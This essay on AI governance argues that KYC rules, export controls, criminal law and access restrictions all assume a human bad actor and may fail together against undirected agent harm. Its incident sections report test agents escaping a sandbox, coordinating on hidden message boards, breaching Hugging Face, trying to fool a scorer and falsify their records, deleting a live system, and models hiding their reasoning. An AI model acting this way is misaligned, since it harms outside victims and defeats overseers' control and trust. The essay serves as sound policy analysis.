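# Do AI misuse rules fail when no human intends the harm?

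## What the four instruments check and whom they look for

Governments and AI companies rely mainly on four instruments to stop people from doing harm with artificial intelligence (AI): know-your-customer rules, export controls, criminal law, and the limits that developers set on access to their models. The four developed separately, and different people apply them, but they rest on a similar premise, the human-bad-actor assumption. It holds that a person, or a company run by people, is behind the harm, can be found, and either intends the harm or knows of it.

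The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools at its disposal. An agent may take many steps with little supervision. The panel, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established, warned in its Preliminary Report of July 2026 that such systems can cause loss and harm "without an identifiable human in the loop". If so, the four instruments might all fail for the same reason, since each may depend on there being such a human. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once because they all depend on one condition. For example, a backup pump is no help in a power cut if it runs off the same mains as the main pump. How likely such a failure is here depends on what each instrument needs in order to work.

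### Who checks what

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to verify who its clients are before serving them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed extending this practice from banking to companies that rent out computing power, because anyone who trains a leading AI model needs a great deal of it. Under their scheme, a provider would check the identity of its largest customers, keep records, and report any customer who matches a high-risk profile to the government. It would refuse customers of concern or disconnect them later, since a provider can shut off rented computing power at any moment. At the time, no US rule required cloud companies to verify their customers in this way.

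An export control requires a seller to obtain a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. The decision depends on the item, its destination, the end user who will receive it and their intended end use. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the advanced chips that train and run large AI models, chiefly to keep them from China. If officials refuse the licence, a seller who ships the goods anyway risks penalties. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that for a criminal conviction prosecutors may have to prove that the seller acted wilfully, meaning that the seller knew the law forbade the sale. The check also happens only once, before export. Egan and Heim point out that nobody can recall a chip afterwards or control what its new owner does with it.

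Criminal law mostly applies after harm has occurred. A prosecutor has to prove a wrongful act and, for most offences, a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*, or the mental element). According to Just Security, most ordinary US statutes require that the defendant acted knowingly, meaning aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, even if unaware of the law. The main federal hacking statute, for example, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. To convict someone of helping with another person's crime, the prosecutor must also prove that the helper wanted the crime to succeed. A conviction brings a fine or prison. If the prosecutor cannot prove a required mental element, the defendant goes free, however serious the damage.

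Access restrictions are set by the developer, the company that trains a model, which decides who may use the model or its more dangerous capabilities. The UN panel's Preliminary Report describes a case from the spring of 2026, when companies tested new models that could find flaws in widely used software. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. An attacker could have used the same capability, so the developers withheld the models from the public and gave them to a select group of organisations. Such restrictions work only while the developer keeps the model on its own computers. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), the panel puts its ability to limit misuse at "almost none". The panel considers current protection insufficient even for closed models, and it notes that companies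 set their own risk thresholds without outside verification.

### One assumption in three parts

The human-bad-actor assumption contains three claims that can fail separately: a human is behind the harm, that person can be identified, and that person intends the harm or knows about it. The instruments do not rely on all three equally.

| Instrument | A human is behind the harm | The human can be identified | The human intends the harm or knows of it |
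|---|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer rule | Needs a person or company as customer, guilty or not | Yes, this is the whole check | No, though a high-risk profile is a rough guess at it |
| Export control | Needs a buyer and a seller, guilty or not | Yes, the end user above all | In part: for some rules on end use, and for criminal penalties |
| Criminal law | Yes | Yes, there must be a defendant | Yes: intent or knowledge, for some offences recklessness |
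| Access restriction | Needs a person or organisation asking for access | Yes | Indirectly: the developer must trust the applicant's purposes |

The entries "guilty or not" matter because a check can work as designed and still not prevent harm. A cloud company can verify an honest customer whose agent then damages somebody else's computers. The check does not prevent the damage because the danger does not lie in the customer's character. This case differs from one where the check cannot run because the name on the account is false or belongs to nobody. Better identity documents would help with false names, but they would not stop an honest customer's agent from causing damage.

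Criminal law is the only one of the four that needs all three claims in full, and Just Security concedes the difficulty. Traditional criminal law presupposes a human agent who can answer for the wrong, and the unpredictability of AI systems "arguably shields" the people who made them. But the mental element has degrees, and the lower ones can cover people who wished nobody any harm. In *People v. Knoller*, a California case that the guide recounts, Marjorie Knoller owned two large dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of her building. She had not set them on anyone, but she had received repeated warnings, there had been some 30 earlier incidents, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold the dogs. The jury convicted her of second-degree murder and other charges, and the state's Supreme Court later held that this form of murder requires only awareness of endangering another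 person's life.

By that reasoning, someone who runs an agent without precautions after watching it break into computers is in a worse position than a first-time user. Companies have still been hard to convict. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives had known of the defect and accepted it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

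In the early 1990s James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. The method helps show how much depends on each claim. A planner lists the assumptions behind a plan. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would need major changes were it false, and vulnerable if events could plausibly make it false during the life of the plan. The assumptions to worry about are both. For those, the planner chooses warning signs to watch for, takes steps to keep the assumption true where possible, and prepares for its failure. Identity is load-bearing for all four instruments, since each needs somebody to check, refuse or charge. Intent is fully load-bearing only in criminal law. An agent with a known but innocent person behind it therefore challenges the assumption about intent, while a system that belongs to nobody challenges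 the one about identity.

### Three cases of harm

Agents cause some harm through plain error and some through misalignment. A misaligned system pursues ends, or uses means, that neither its developer nor its user wanted. The UN panel returned to this distinction in a September 2026 brief, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length. Greater competence usually reduces errors caused by missing knowledge or a misread request, but it can make a misaligned system more harmful because the system pursues the unwanted goal more effectively.

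It also matters who was running the system. The operator is the company or person that runs a model as an agent, and may also be the developer that trained it.

Directed harm is harm that a person uses an AI system to cause. A common example is a fraudster who has a chatbot write a thousand e-mails in a bank's name, each tailored to its recipient. A human intends the harm, so the only doubt is whether anyone can identify them. The instruments were made for this case, and the usual difficulties in applying them, such as false names and foreign servers, are the same as in any police work.

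Undirected harm with a known operator is harm that an agent causes without being told to, when the person or company running it can be identified. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* gives an example. An Australian man reportedly asked an agent to get him into a heavily booked Pilates class. The agent booked further ahead than the gym permitted and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list. The man is easy to identify and he set the agent to work, but he did not intend the harm to the other customer. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that such incidents illustrate the alignment problem, in which a system achieves the objective it was given in a way that its operator did not intend.

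Undirected harm with no operator comes from a system that no one controls any longer or whose operator nobody can find. Suppose a small firm puts an agent on a rented server to chase unpaid invoices, then goes out of business, and the agent keeps sending demands to people who owe nothing until the prepaid rent runs out. A more serious version would involve autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to new computers and keeps running there. Egan and Heim raised this in a 2023 footnote, imagining a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power. All four instruments depend on identifying someone, and in these cases identity is in doubt as well as intent.

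### Misuse, accident and structure

The way researchers first sorted the risks of AI partly shaped the instruments. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an influential early report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, examined how attackers might use AI against digital, physical and political security. Its definition of the subject included intent, as the title suggests.

A year later, dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents had become a prevailing approach, according to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Misuse covers people's unethical use of AI, most clearly when their motives are malicious, with examples such as faked videos and automated phishing. Accidents are harms from system behaviour that nobody intended, such as a collision after a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, in which technology changes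 the circumstances of a decision and so pushes even competent, well-meaning people towards dangerous choices. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent reading, its interlocking timetables forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped to bring on a war that many of them regarded as defensive.

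People who worry about misuse try to change a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, while people who worry about accidents want more careful and competent engineers. All four instruments take the misuse approach, with criminal law targeting incentives and the other three targeting access. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both perspectives tend to look no further back in the causal chain than the person who misused the technology or the system that failed.

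The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in Arizona in 2018 gives their objection some force. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, but investigators established that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its rivals, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. According to Just Security, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and charged the backup driver, who had let a streaming device distract her. In the terms used above, this was undirected harm with a known operator, and criminal law reached the distracted driver but not the reasons the brake was off.

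The word "accident" can also mislead by suggesting that nobody is to blame. A commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong forum post about existential risk from AI, placed negligent but unintended harms somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people can call a product's failure an accident and still blame its maker, as they do with Boeing and the 737 MAX crashes. Shah's usage fits the law better. A company can be made to pay damages for negligence without any proof that it wanted the harm, so someone may be answerable even when nobody was malicious.

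### Loss of control

Current assessments keep the older division. The International AI Safety Report 2026 treats loss of control as a malfunction risk, separate from misuse, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy. The UN panel's September brief defines loss of control as a situation in which "humans cannot reliably direct ...", according to the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, did not include a malicious human among the three conditions he said could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

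Hindustan Times uses the term more loosely, for any action outside a system's intended rules, goals or oversight that makes the system difficult to stop, steer or reverse. It also reports a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, of 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026. That figure seems too high for the panel's stricter definition and more plausibly measures how often agents overstep their instructions. Thickstun warned against treating every such incident as "rogue AI", and said that the scenario in which humans can no longer control a rapidly improving system does not seem to have happened. The panel does not predict severe loss of control in its brief, nor does it accept the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

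The stricter definition is the useful one for law and regulation because it separates harm that an operator can still stop from harm that no operator can. While the operator can still switch an agent off, officials can order the operator to do so. If control is permanently lost, there is no longer an operator in any practical sense, even when everyone knows which company once ran the system. A court could still make that company pay, but ordering it to stop the system would not work.

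## The 2026 incidents in which no person intended the harm

In every confirmed case from 2026 in which an AI agent broke into outside systems unasked, a company was running the agent, and most of the agents were being tested. These are cases of undirected harm with a known operator. But the victims rarely identified the operator themselves, and none of the four instruments can work until someone does. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

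### The task that OpenAI set

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a routine test of how well the company's models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells commercially, and an internal research model of similar size that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used the research model, and OpenAI did not intend to release it.

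OpenAI ran many copies of both models as agents and gave each copy a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a practice program through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Nobody asked the agents to attack a real company. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with such attacks. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

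OpenAI later invited three outside researchers to spend six days at the company studying how the agents had behaved. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the benchmark's makers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which nobody could break into the program through the specified flaw. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks.

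### Warnings from May to July

Agents had already behaved in this way during training. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent needed internet access to open the linked documents for a spreadsheet it had to complete. It tried and failed to break into the internal service that supplied OpenAI's agents with software packages. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note in the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service was also a message board that no employee had set up. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed both an agent using the board and the forbidden internet access.

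On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents carried on until their traffic brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI then took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.

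Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. One team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Earlier warnings counted heavily against Marjorie Knoller when her dogs killed a neighbour, but she had received all of them herself, whereas knowledge at OpenAI was spread among different people.

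### Thirteen days from escape to disclosure

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed. They used another flaw in the package service, one that neither OpenAI nor the service's developer had known about. That evening one agent started a new message board, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. Wijk and colleagues found that by the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

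OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and only a small minority were on the board. But of the 533 agents active there around the time of the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. Some agents acted as coordinators, though OpenAI had given no agent the job of managing the others. One sent out hundreds of assignments, at times about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Others recruited agents to run experiments that were likely to make those agents fail their own tasks.

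On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and it posted them for the other agents. The agents entered the company's production systems the next day. In under 13 hours they went from running commands in one small part of those systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of linked computers. They also copied four private code repositories and used accounts belonging to customers of other services, including a rented computer at the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

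The agents read much less than this access would have allowed. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the tests. They also read technical records of search queries. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download. The company still had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists.

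OpenAI first noticed a problem on 19 July, eleven days after the escape, when a monitoring tool picked up unusual activity on the company's own infrastructure, which agents had gone on to attack. On 20 July, investigators connected this attack to the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI stopped the tests. It announced its part in the breach the next day and ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July. OpenAI had not lost control in the UN panel's strict sense, because it could stop the agents as soon as it knew what they were doing, but it did not know for most of two weeks.

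### What the agents were after

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI would score their test. Within hours of the message board's creation, they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check whether each agent had obtained its flag in the intended way. They looked for ways to deceive this scorer and hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show how it worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents cared more about understanding the scorer than about stealing answer keys. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

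Earlier accounts focused more on stolen answers. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets and may not have considered this cheating. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a later correction to the published account replaced strong language about answer keys with a more cautious statement about apparent connections.

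The agents' own records show that they registered the breach as wrong. In the reasoning they wrote out before acting, agents described the attack as unethical and outside their tasks. They joined anyway, saying that the research into cheating would help the other agents. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% falsified it in small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents aimed to deceive the automated scorer, never a human.

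If a human defendant had reasoned this way, it would be strong evidence of a guilty mind. But under criminal law the guilty mind must be a person's, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

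OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published text. The researchers worked from about 1,300 records of individual agents. The records were so long that AI tools, which the researchers call often unreliable, did most of the reading. The researchers could not question the research model. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. These limits make the counts approximate. The finding on motive is firmer because it is also based on what the agents wrote to one another at the time.

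### How Hugging Face learned whose agents they were

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from its logs (17,613 by Dubach's sum of the daily totals). From these it could tell how the agents had got in, which credentials they had touched and which of their actions had been decoys, but not whose agents they were.

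The company informed the police and considered two explanations. Either somebody had tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safety rules, or somebody was using an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, with no restrictions. Both explanations assumed a human bad actor who had picked a tool and got round its limits. In fact the models were running inside their developer, which had lifted the limits itself for a test, so police looking for a dishonest customer or an anonymous downloader would not have found one.

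On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. Three days later OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. It had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package service in its evidence. These were clues to who operated the agents, but neither company made the connection until they compared records. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one.

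The logs were a poor guide to whether a person had sent the agents, because the agents used ordinary methods. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that the intrusion was new in its speed and autonomy, not in its techniques. A victim can infer from the speed that software is doing the work, as Hugging Face did, and still not know whether a person sent it. Mistaking the breach for a deliberate attack could have had serious consequences. Schneier argues that the same breach by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. For the five days between the two announcements, Hugging Face had no public explanation that would have ruled this out.

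Developers' safety filters, which had been switched off for the agents that carried out the attack, also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers.

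### Other developers and other victims

Later in July Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three incidents of its own after reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to a summary by the Indian strategic studies institute CAPSS (2026). Claude models had reached the internet from another company's testing environment and entered the live systems of three organisations. Anthropic explained that the models had treated real systems as part of the simulated exercise, which had presented one real organisation under a fictional name. OpenAI's agents had written that their attack was out of bounds, while Claude apparently did not distinguish the exercise from the real world. In both cases, nobody at the company had wanted a break-in.

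Incidents were evidently rare among Anthropic's tests, but a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests can expect some. Anthropic found them only by reviewing its records. OpenAI has acknowledged further incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the company Irregular. Dubach reports that OpenAI described these as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

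Governments have been among the victims. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says that one of OpenAI's agents broke into a national healthcare database in Australia during a research task, and that the case became public in September. NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* groups this case with breaches of some US government sites, and lists Google among the developers that have told affected companies and governments about incidents. ITPro also says that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches by their agents. Neither company has confirmed that number, and it may well include many trivial events.

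The clearest evidence that victims can miss such intrusions comes from India. On 15 October CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, announced that several AI developers had voluntarily reported that their models, during research and evaluation, had entered the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data. *AI agents accessed Indian firms' records without authorisation* (Aryan, 2026) reports that the agents got in through ordinary lapses such as exposed passwords, and that in separate operations they found and used the same exposed credential again. None of the organisations had noticed. Indian organisations must report a cyber incident within six hours of noticing it, so the requirement does not cover incidents they never notice.

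CERT-In named neither the developers nor the victims. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* cites an unnamed senior official who said the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company had responded by the time of publication, so the attribution rests on that one source. In one case, agents working with an American company's data got into the systems of an IT firm in Noida, near Delhi, that did backend work for the company. The official said the damage was relatively limited because the developers had found the intrusions and given warning in time. CERT-In treated these cases separately from a criminal campaign in which people used AI agents to attack Indian companies for money.

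*First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an investigation by Spain's data protection agency into a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data. This case may not belong with the others, because it can count as undirected harm only if the agency establishes that no person directed the agent.

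### Why the confirmed cases all have operators

Each of these incidents has a known operator partly because of how it came to light. Anthropic found its cases by searching its own test records, and the developers in the Indian cases found theirs in internal reviews. Hugging Face caught the intruders itself but needed OpenAI to identify them. A system that nobody runs has no owner to review its records or come forward. If such a system had broken into an Indian company just as quietly, the company would probably not know, and an investigator who found traces might attribute them to an unknown criminal. The lack of a confirmed case without an operator is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred.

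Public records have the same limitation. Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of agents' harmful actions that their operators did not intend, a definition that assumes every agent has an operator. By 30 October it listed 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the cause. OpenAI was faster than the median, disclosing its agents' escape 13 days after it happened.

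Testing is overrepresented for a similar reason. Developers keep detailed records of their tests, while many businesses that use agents know little about what the agents are doing. Zack Korman, who heads the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that the danger rises sharply when someone gives an agent a long, difficult task and walks away. People do that at work as well as in laboratories, and the agent that cancelled a stranger's Pilates booking was in ordinary use. But hacking tests are also more dangerous than ordinary use, because developers remove filters and direct agents to break into systems. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If those safeguards work as OpenAI says, ordinary users are less exposed than the list of incidents suggests.

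The four instruments had little to act on in any of these cases. When developers test their own models, there is no outside customer to verify. The agents at Hugging Face used real people's credentials, so an identity check on those accounts would have led to users whose passwords had leaked. There was no sale or shipment to which export controls could apply. OpenAI did restrict access to its research model to a few employees, but the harm came from inside that group. Criminal law became relevant when Hugging Face went to the police, before anyone knew that there might be no human attacker.

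| Incident | Operator known? | Who identified it | Harm | Instruments that applied at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Yes, OpenAI, from 20 July | OpenAI, after comparing records with the victim | Agents copied private data and code and took credentials | Access restriction, which did not prevent the harm; criminal law, through a police report |
| Three organisations, disclosed in July | Yes, Anthropic | Anthropic, in a review of its own tests | Unauthorised access to live systems | Criminal law at most |
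| Australian healthcare database, reported in September | Yes, OpenAI | Press reports name OpenAI | Unauthorised access | Criminal law at most |
| Indian organisations, disclosed in October | Yes, to CERT-In; an unnamed official says OpenAI and Anthropic | The developers, in internal reviews | Agents read business records, including personal data | Criminal law at most |
| Spanish data breach, reported in September | Not confirmed | The regulator is investigating | Alleged access to personal data | Criminal law, if a person directed the agent |

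## The view that the instruments fail together

The four instruments had little to act on in the incidents of 2026. Each may have its own gap, which lawmakers could close separately. A more pessimistic view is that the gaps have a single cause. All four instruments work on people, either by checking them beforehand or by threatening them with a penalty. Neither method has much effect when nobody means any harm, so a fifth rule of the same sort would have the same weakness.

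No author appears to have argued that all four instruments fail together. The argument has to be assembled from writers who discussed a single instrument or other kinds of rules, and most of them argued only part of it.

### The argument in five steps

1. Each of the four instruments prevents harm by screening people before they obtain something useful, or by deterring them with the prospect of a penalty.
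2. Screening stops a harm only if the check turns up something wrong with the person. Deterrence stops it only if the person would otherwise have chosen to cause it.
3. When an agent causes harm that nobody told it to cause, its operator may be honest, and nobody has made a choice that a threat could change.
4. All four instruments are therefore weak against undirected harm, and they are weak in the same cases.
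5. Another instrument that screens or deters people will be weak in those cases too, so adding it does little to reduce undirected harm.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, describes an incident that fits these steps. In December 2025, a coding agent at the cloud company Amazon Web Services had a routine bug to fix. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, and the service was down for 13 hours. If someone had applied all four instruments, an identity check would have found a legitimate user, and an export official would have had no shipment to examine. The agent was authorised to access the system, and a prosecutor would have found nobody who wanted an outage.

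It is enough for the argument that the instruments rarely prevent undirected harm and that the harms they miss are mostly the same. An identity check might still happen to turn away a careless customer whose agent would have caused damage, and a developer that limits a model to a few users leaves fewer people to make mistakes with it.

The claim about deterrence is the easiest to dispute. Penalties can deter carelessness as well as intentional harm, and a company that expects to pay for damage its agents cause may watch them more closely even if it never intended any. The argument holds only to the extent that the four instruments penalise intent or knowledge and leave carelessness to other laws.

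### What writers on single instruments have claimed

*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) gives the clearest statement of this view for hacking law, which it describes as assuming that a human intended the break-in. AI agents are now testing that assumption, and Sokhansanj suggests that Congress may have to act.

The FBI may weaken the deterrent further. Its director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should pursue people who created such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026). If the FBI follows that policy, a company whose agents escape from a test has little reason to fear an investigation. Some legal experts told the newspaper that a criminal case would be extremely hard to make anyway, because there is no evidence that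 anyone designed the models to break into other networks.

Prosecuting the company instead of its staff runs into the same problem. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a US corporation's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, finds that liability in Britain often depends on what people expected, knew or intended when they acted, and that AI agents could challenge this basis for liability.

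Writers on identity checks make a similar assumption about who will be checked. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents know-your-customer rules as a way to verify clients' identity and intent and to deter misuse of rented computing power. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and make payments, notes that the financial rules on which such schemes are modelled assume a human account holder. When an agent controls a digital wallet and spends from it independently, it is unclear who the customer is. The survey proposes verifying whoever deploys the agent and binding that person's legal identity to it, which would tell a bank whom to contact, but only after the damage was done.

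The claim about export controls and access restrictions rests on how these instruments work, not on any particular author. Under export controls an official assesses the buyer, and under access restrictions a developer assesses the applicant. Neither learns much from this about what a model might do unprompted when its user is trustworthy.

Two works make broader claims. In *Control Failure*, an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, Dillingham responded to the Hugging Face breach by urging policymakers to stop thinking of AI risk only as deliberate misuse by humans. Dillingham also says that almost no law is built to cover a developer's internal testing, where the breach began. But Dillingham's main complaint is about timing. A rule that applies when a company releases a model comes too late for harm during testing, and it would also come too late if a malicious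 employee caused that harm.

Bollinger and colleagues find several kinds of regulation unsuited to loss of control, for different reasons. Regulation that sorts AI systems by risk was designed mainly for foreseeable misuse and safety failures. Ethical guidelines are voluntary. Rules that officials revise from experience are poorly suited to irreversible harm. Lawmakers could fix these faults one by one, so this is a weaker claim than saying that the regulations share a fault.

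*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of the 2026 incidents by two Georgetown University criminologists, gives a reason to doubt that the agent breaking the rules can itself be deterred. It cites experiments in which researchers penalised models for what they wrote in their visible reasoning, and the reasoning became harder to monitor. The models may have learned to hide the evidence. Awareness of wrongdoing also failed to stop agents at Hugging Face, where they described the attack as unethical and joined it.

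### Common-cause failure in numbers

Several imperfect safeguards can give excellent protection if they fail at different times. Dung and Mai (2025) make this point about technical methods for keeping AI systems safe in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, and the same arithmetic applies to legal instruments. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are unrelated, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion times. If they all fail in exactly the same conditions, they will fail together one time in ten, so nine of them add no protection.

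The four instruments probably lie between these extremes. The following example uses invented figures to illustrate the mechanism. There are 1,000 cases that would end in harm if nothing stopped them. People direct 800 of them, and the other 200 are undirected. Each instrument stops half of the directed harms that reach it but only 5% of the undirected ones. Within each group, the instruments succeed or fail independently.

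Fifty directed harms (800 × 0.5⁴) and about 163 undirected harms (200 × 0.95⁴) get past all four instruments. That is about 213 of the original 1,000, so all four fail in about 21% of cases.

Each instrument misses 400 directed harms and 190 undirected ones, a failure rate of 59%. An official who knew only this average rate and treated the four instruments as independent would expect all four to fail together about 12% of the time (0.59⁴). That estimate is much too low, because a harm that the first instrument misses is more likely than average to be undirected, so the other three will probably miss it too.

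If lawmakers add a fifth instrument of the same kind as the others, it halves the directed harms that remain but stops only 5% of the undirected ones. The total falls much further if the fifth instrument is of a different kind that stops half of all harms, directed or not.

| Instruments in place | Directed harms that get through (of 800) | Undirected harms that get through (of 200) | Total (of 1,000) |
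|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the same kind | 50 | 163 | 213 (21%) |
| Five of the same kind | 25 | 155 | 180 (18%) |
| Four of the same kind and one that stops half of both | 25 | 81 | 106 (11%) |

A fifth instrument of the same kind stops 33 more harms, 25 of them directed. Lawmakers would have to add nine instruments of the old kind, for thirteen in all, to match the one different instrument. Dung and Mai draw the same lesson for technical research. They argue that a safeguard that fails in different conditions from the rest can be worth more than a better one that fails when the rest do.

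The result depends heavily on the assumption that one harm in five is undirected. If it were one in fifty, all four instruments would fail in about 7.8% of cases, and the official's simple calculation would give 6.7%, which is close enough for most purposes. Public counts of incidents are too incomplete to show the real proportion. The calculation also treats all harms as equally serious. A single undirected disaster could matter more than hundreds of frauds, so a small proportion of undirected harms would not be reassuring.

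### What a different kind of instrument would be

Criminology offers a way to tell whether an instrument differs in kind from the old ones. Lemieux and Abouzeid observe that criminologists have studied AI mainly as a tool for human offenders. Yet one established theory, routine activity theory, deliberately leaves motive aside. It holds that a crime occurs when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. Later versions added place managers, the people who control the setting, such as landlords or network administrators.

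The four instruments focus on the offender. A cloud company is a place manager, but a know-your-customer rule makes it check the customer rather than what the customer's programs are doing. Guardians and place managers can prevent harm without knowing anyone's motive. In late July 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access during an evaluation. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Among other things, they created fake identities to persuade the maintainer of real software to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, which would have worked equally well against a human criminal.

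A rule that no agent may delete a live system without a second person's approval would also have prevented the Amazon outage, if the agent could not get round it. That condition is hard to meet. OpenAI's sandbox was also a control on the setting, and the agents found a way out of it. Criminologists use the term displacement when an offender whose usual route is blocked looks for another. Lemieux and Abouzeid present their account as a plausible use of the theory, and say that 18 incidents selected because they were disclosed cannot test it. The calculation's 50% success rate for the different instrument is therefore only an assumption.

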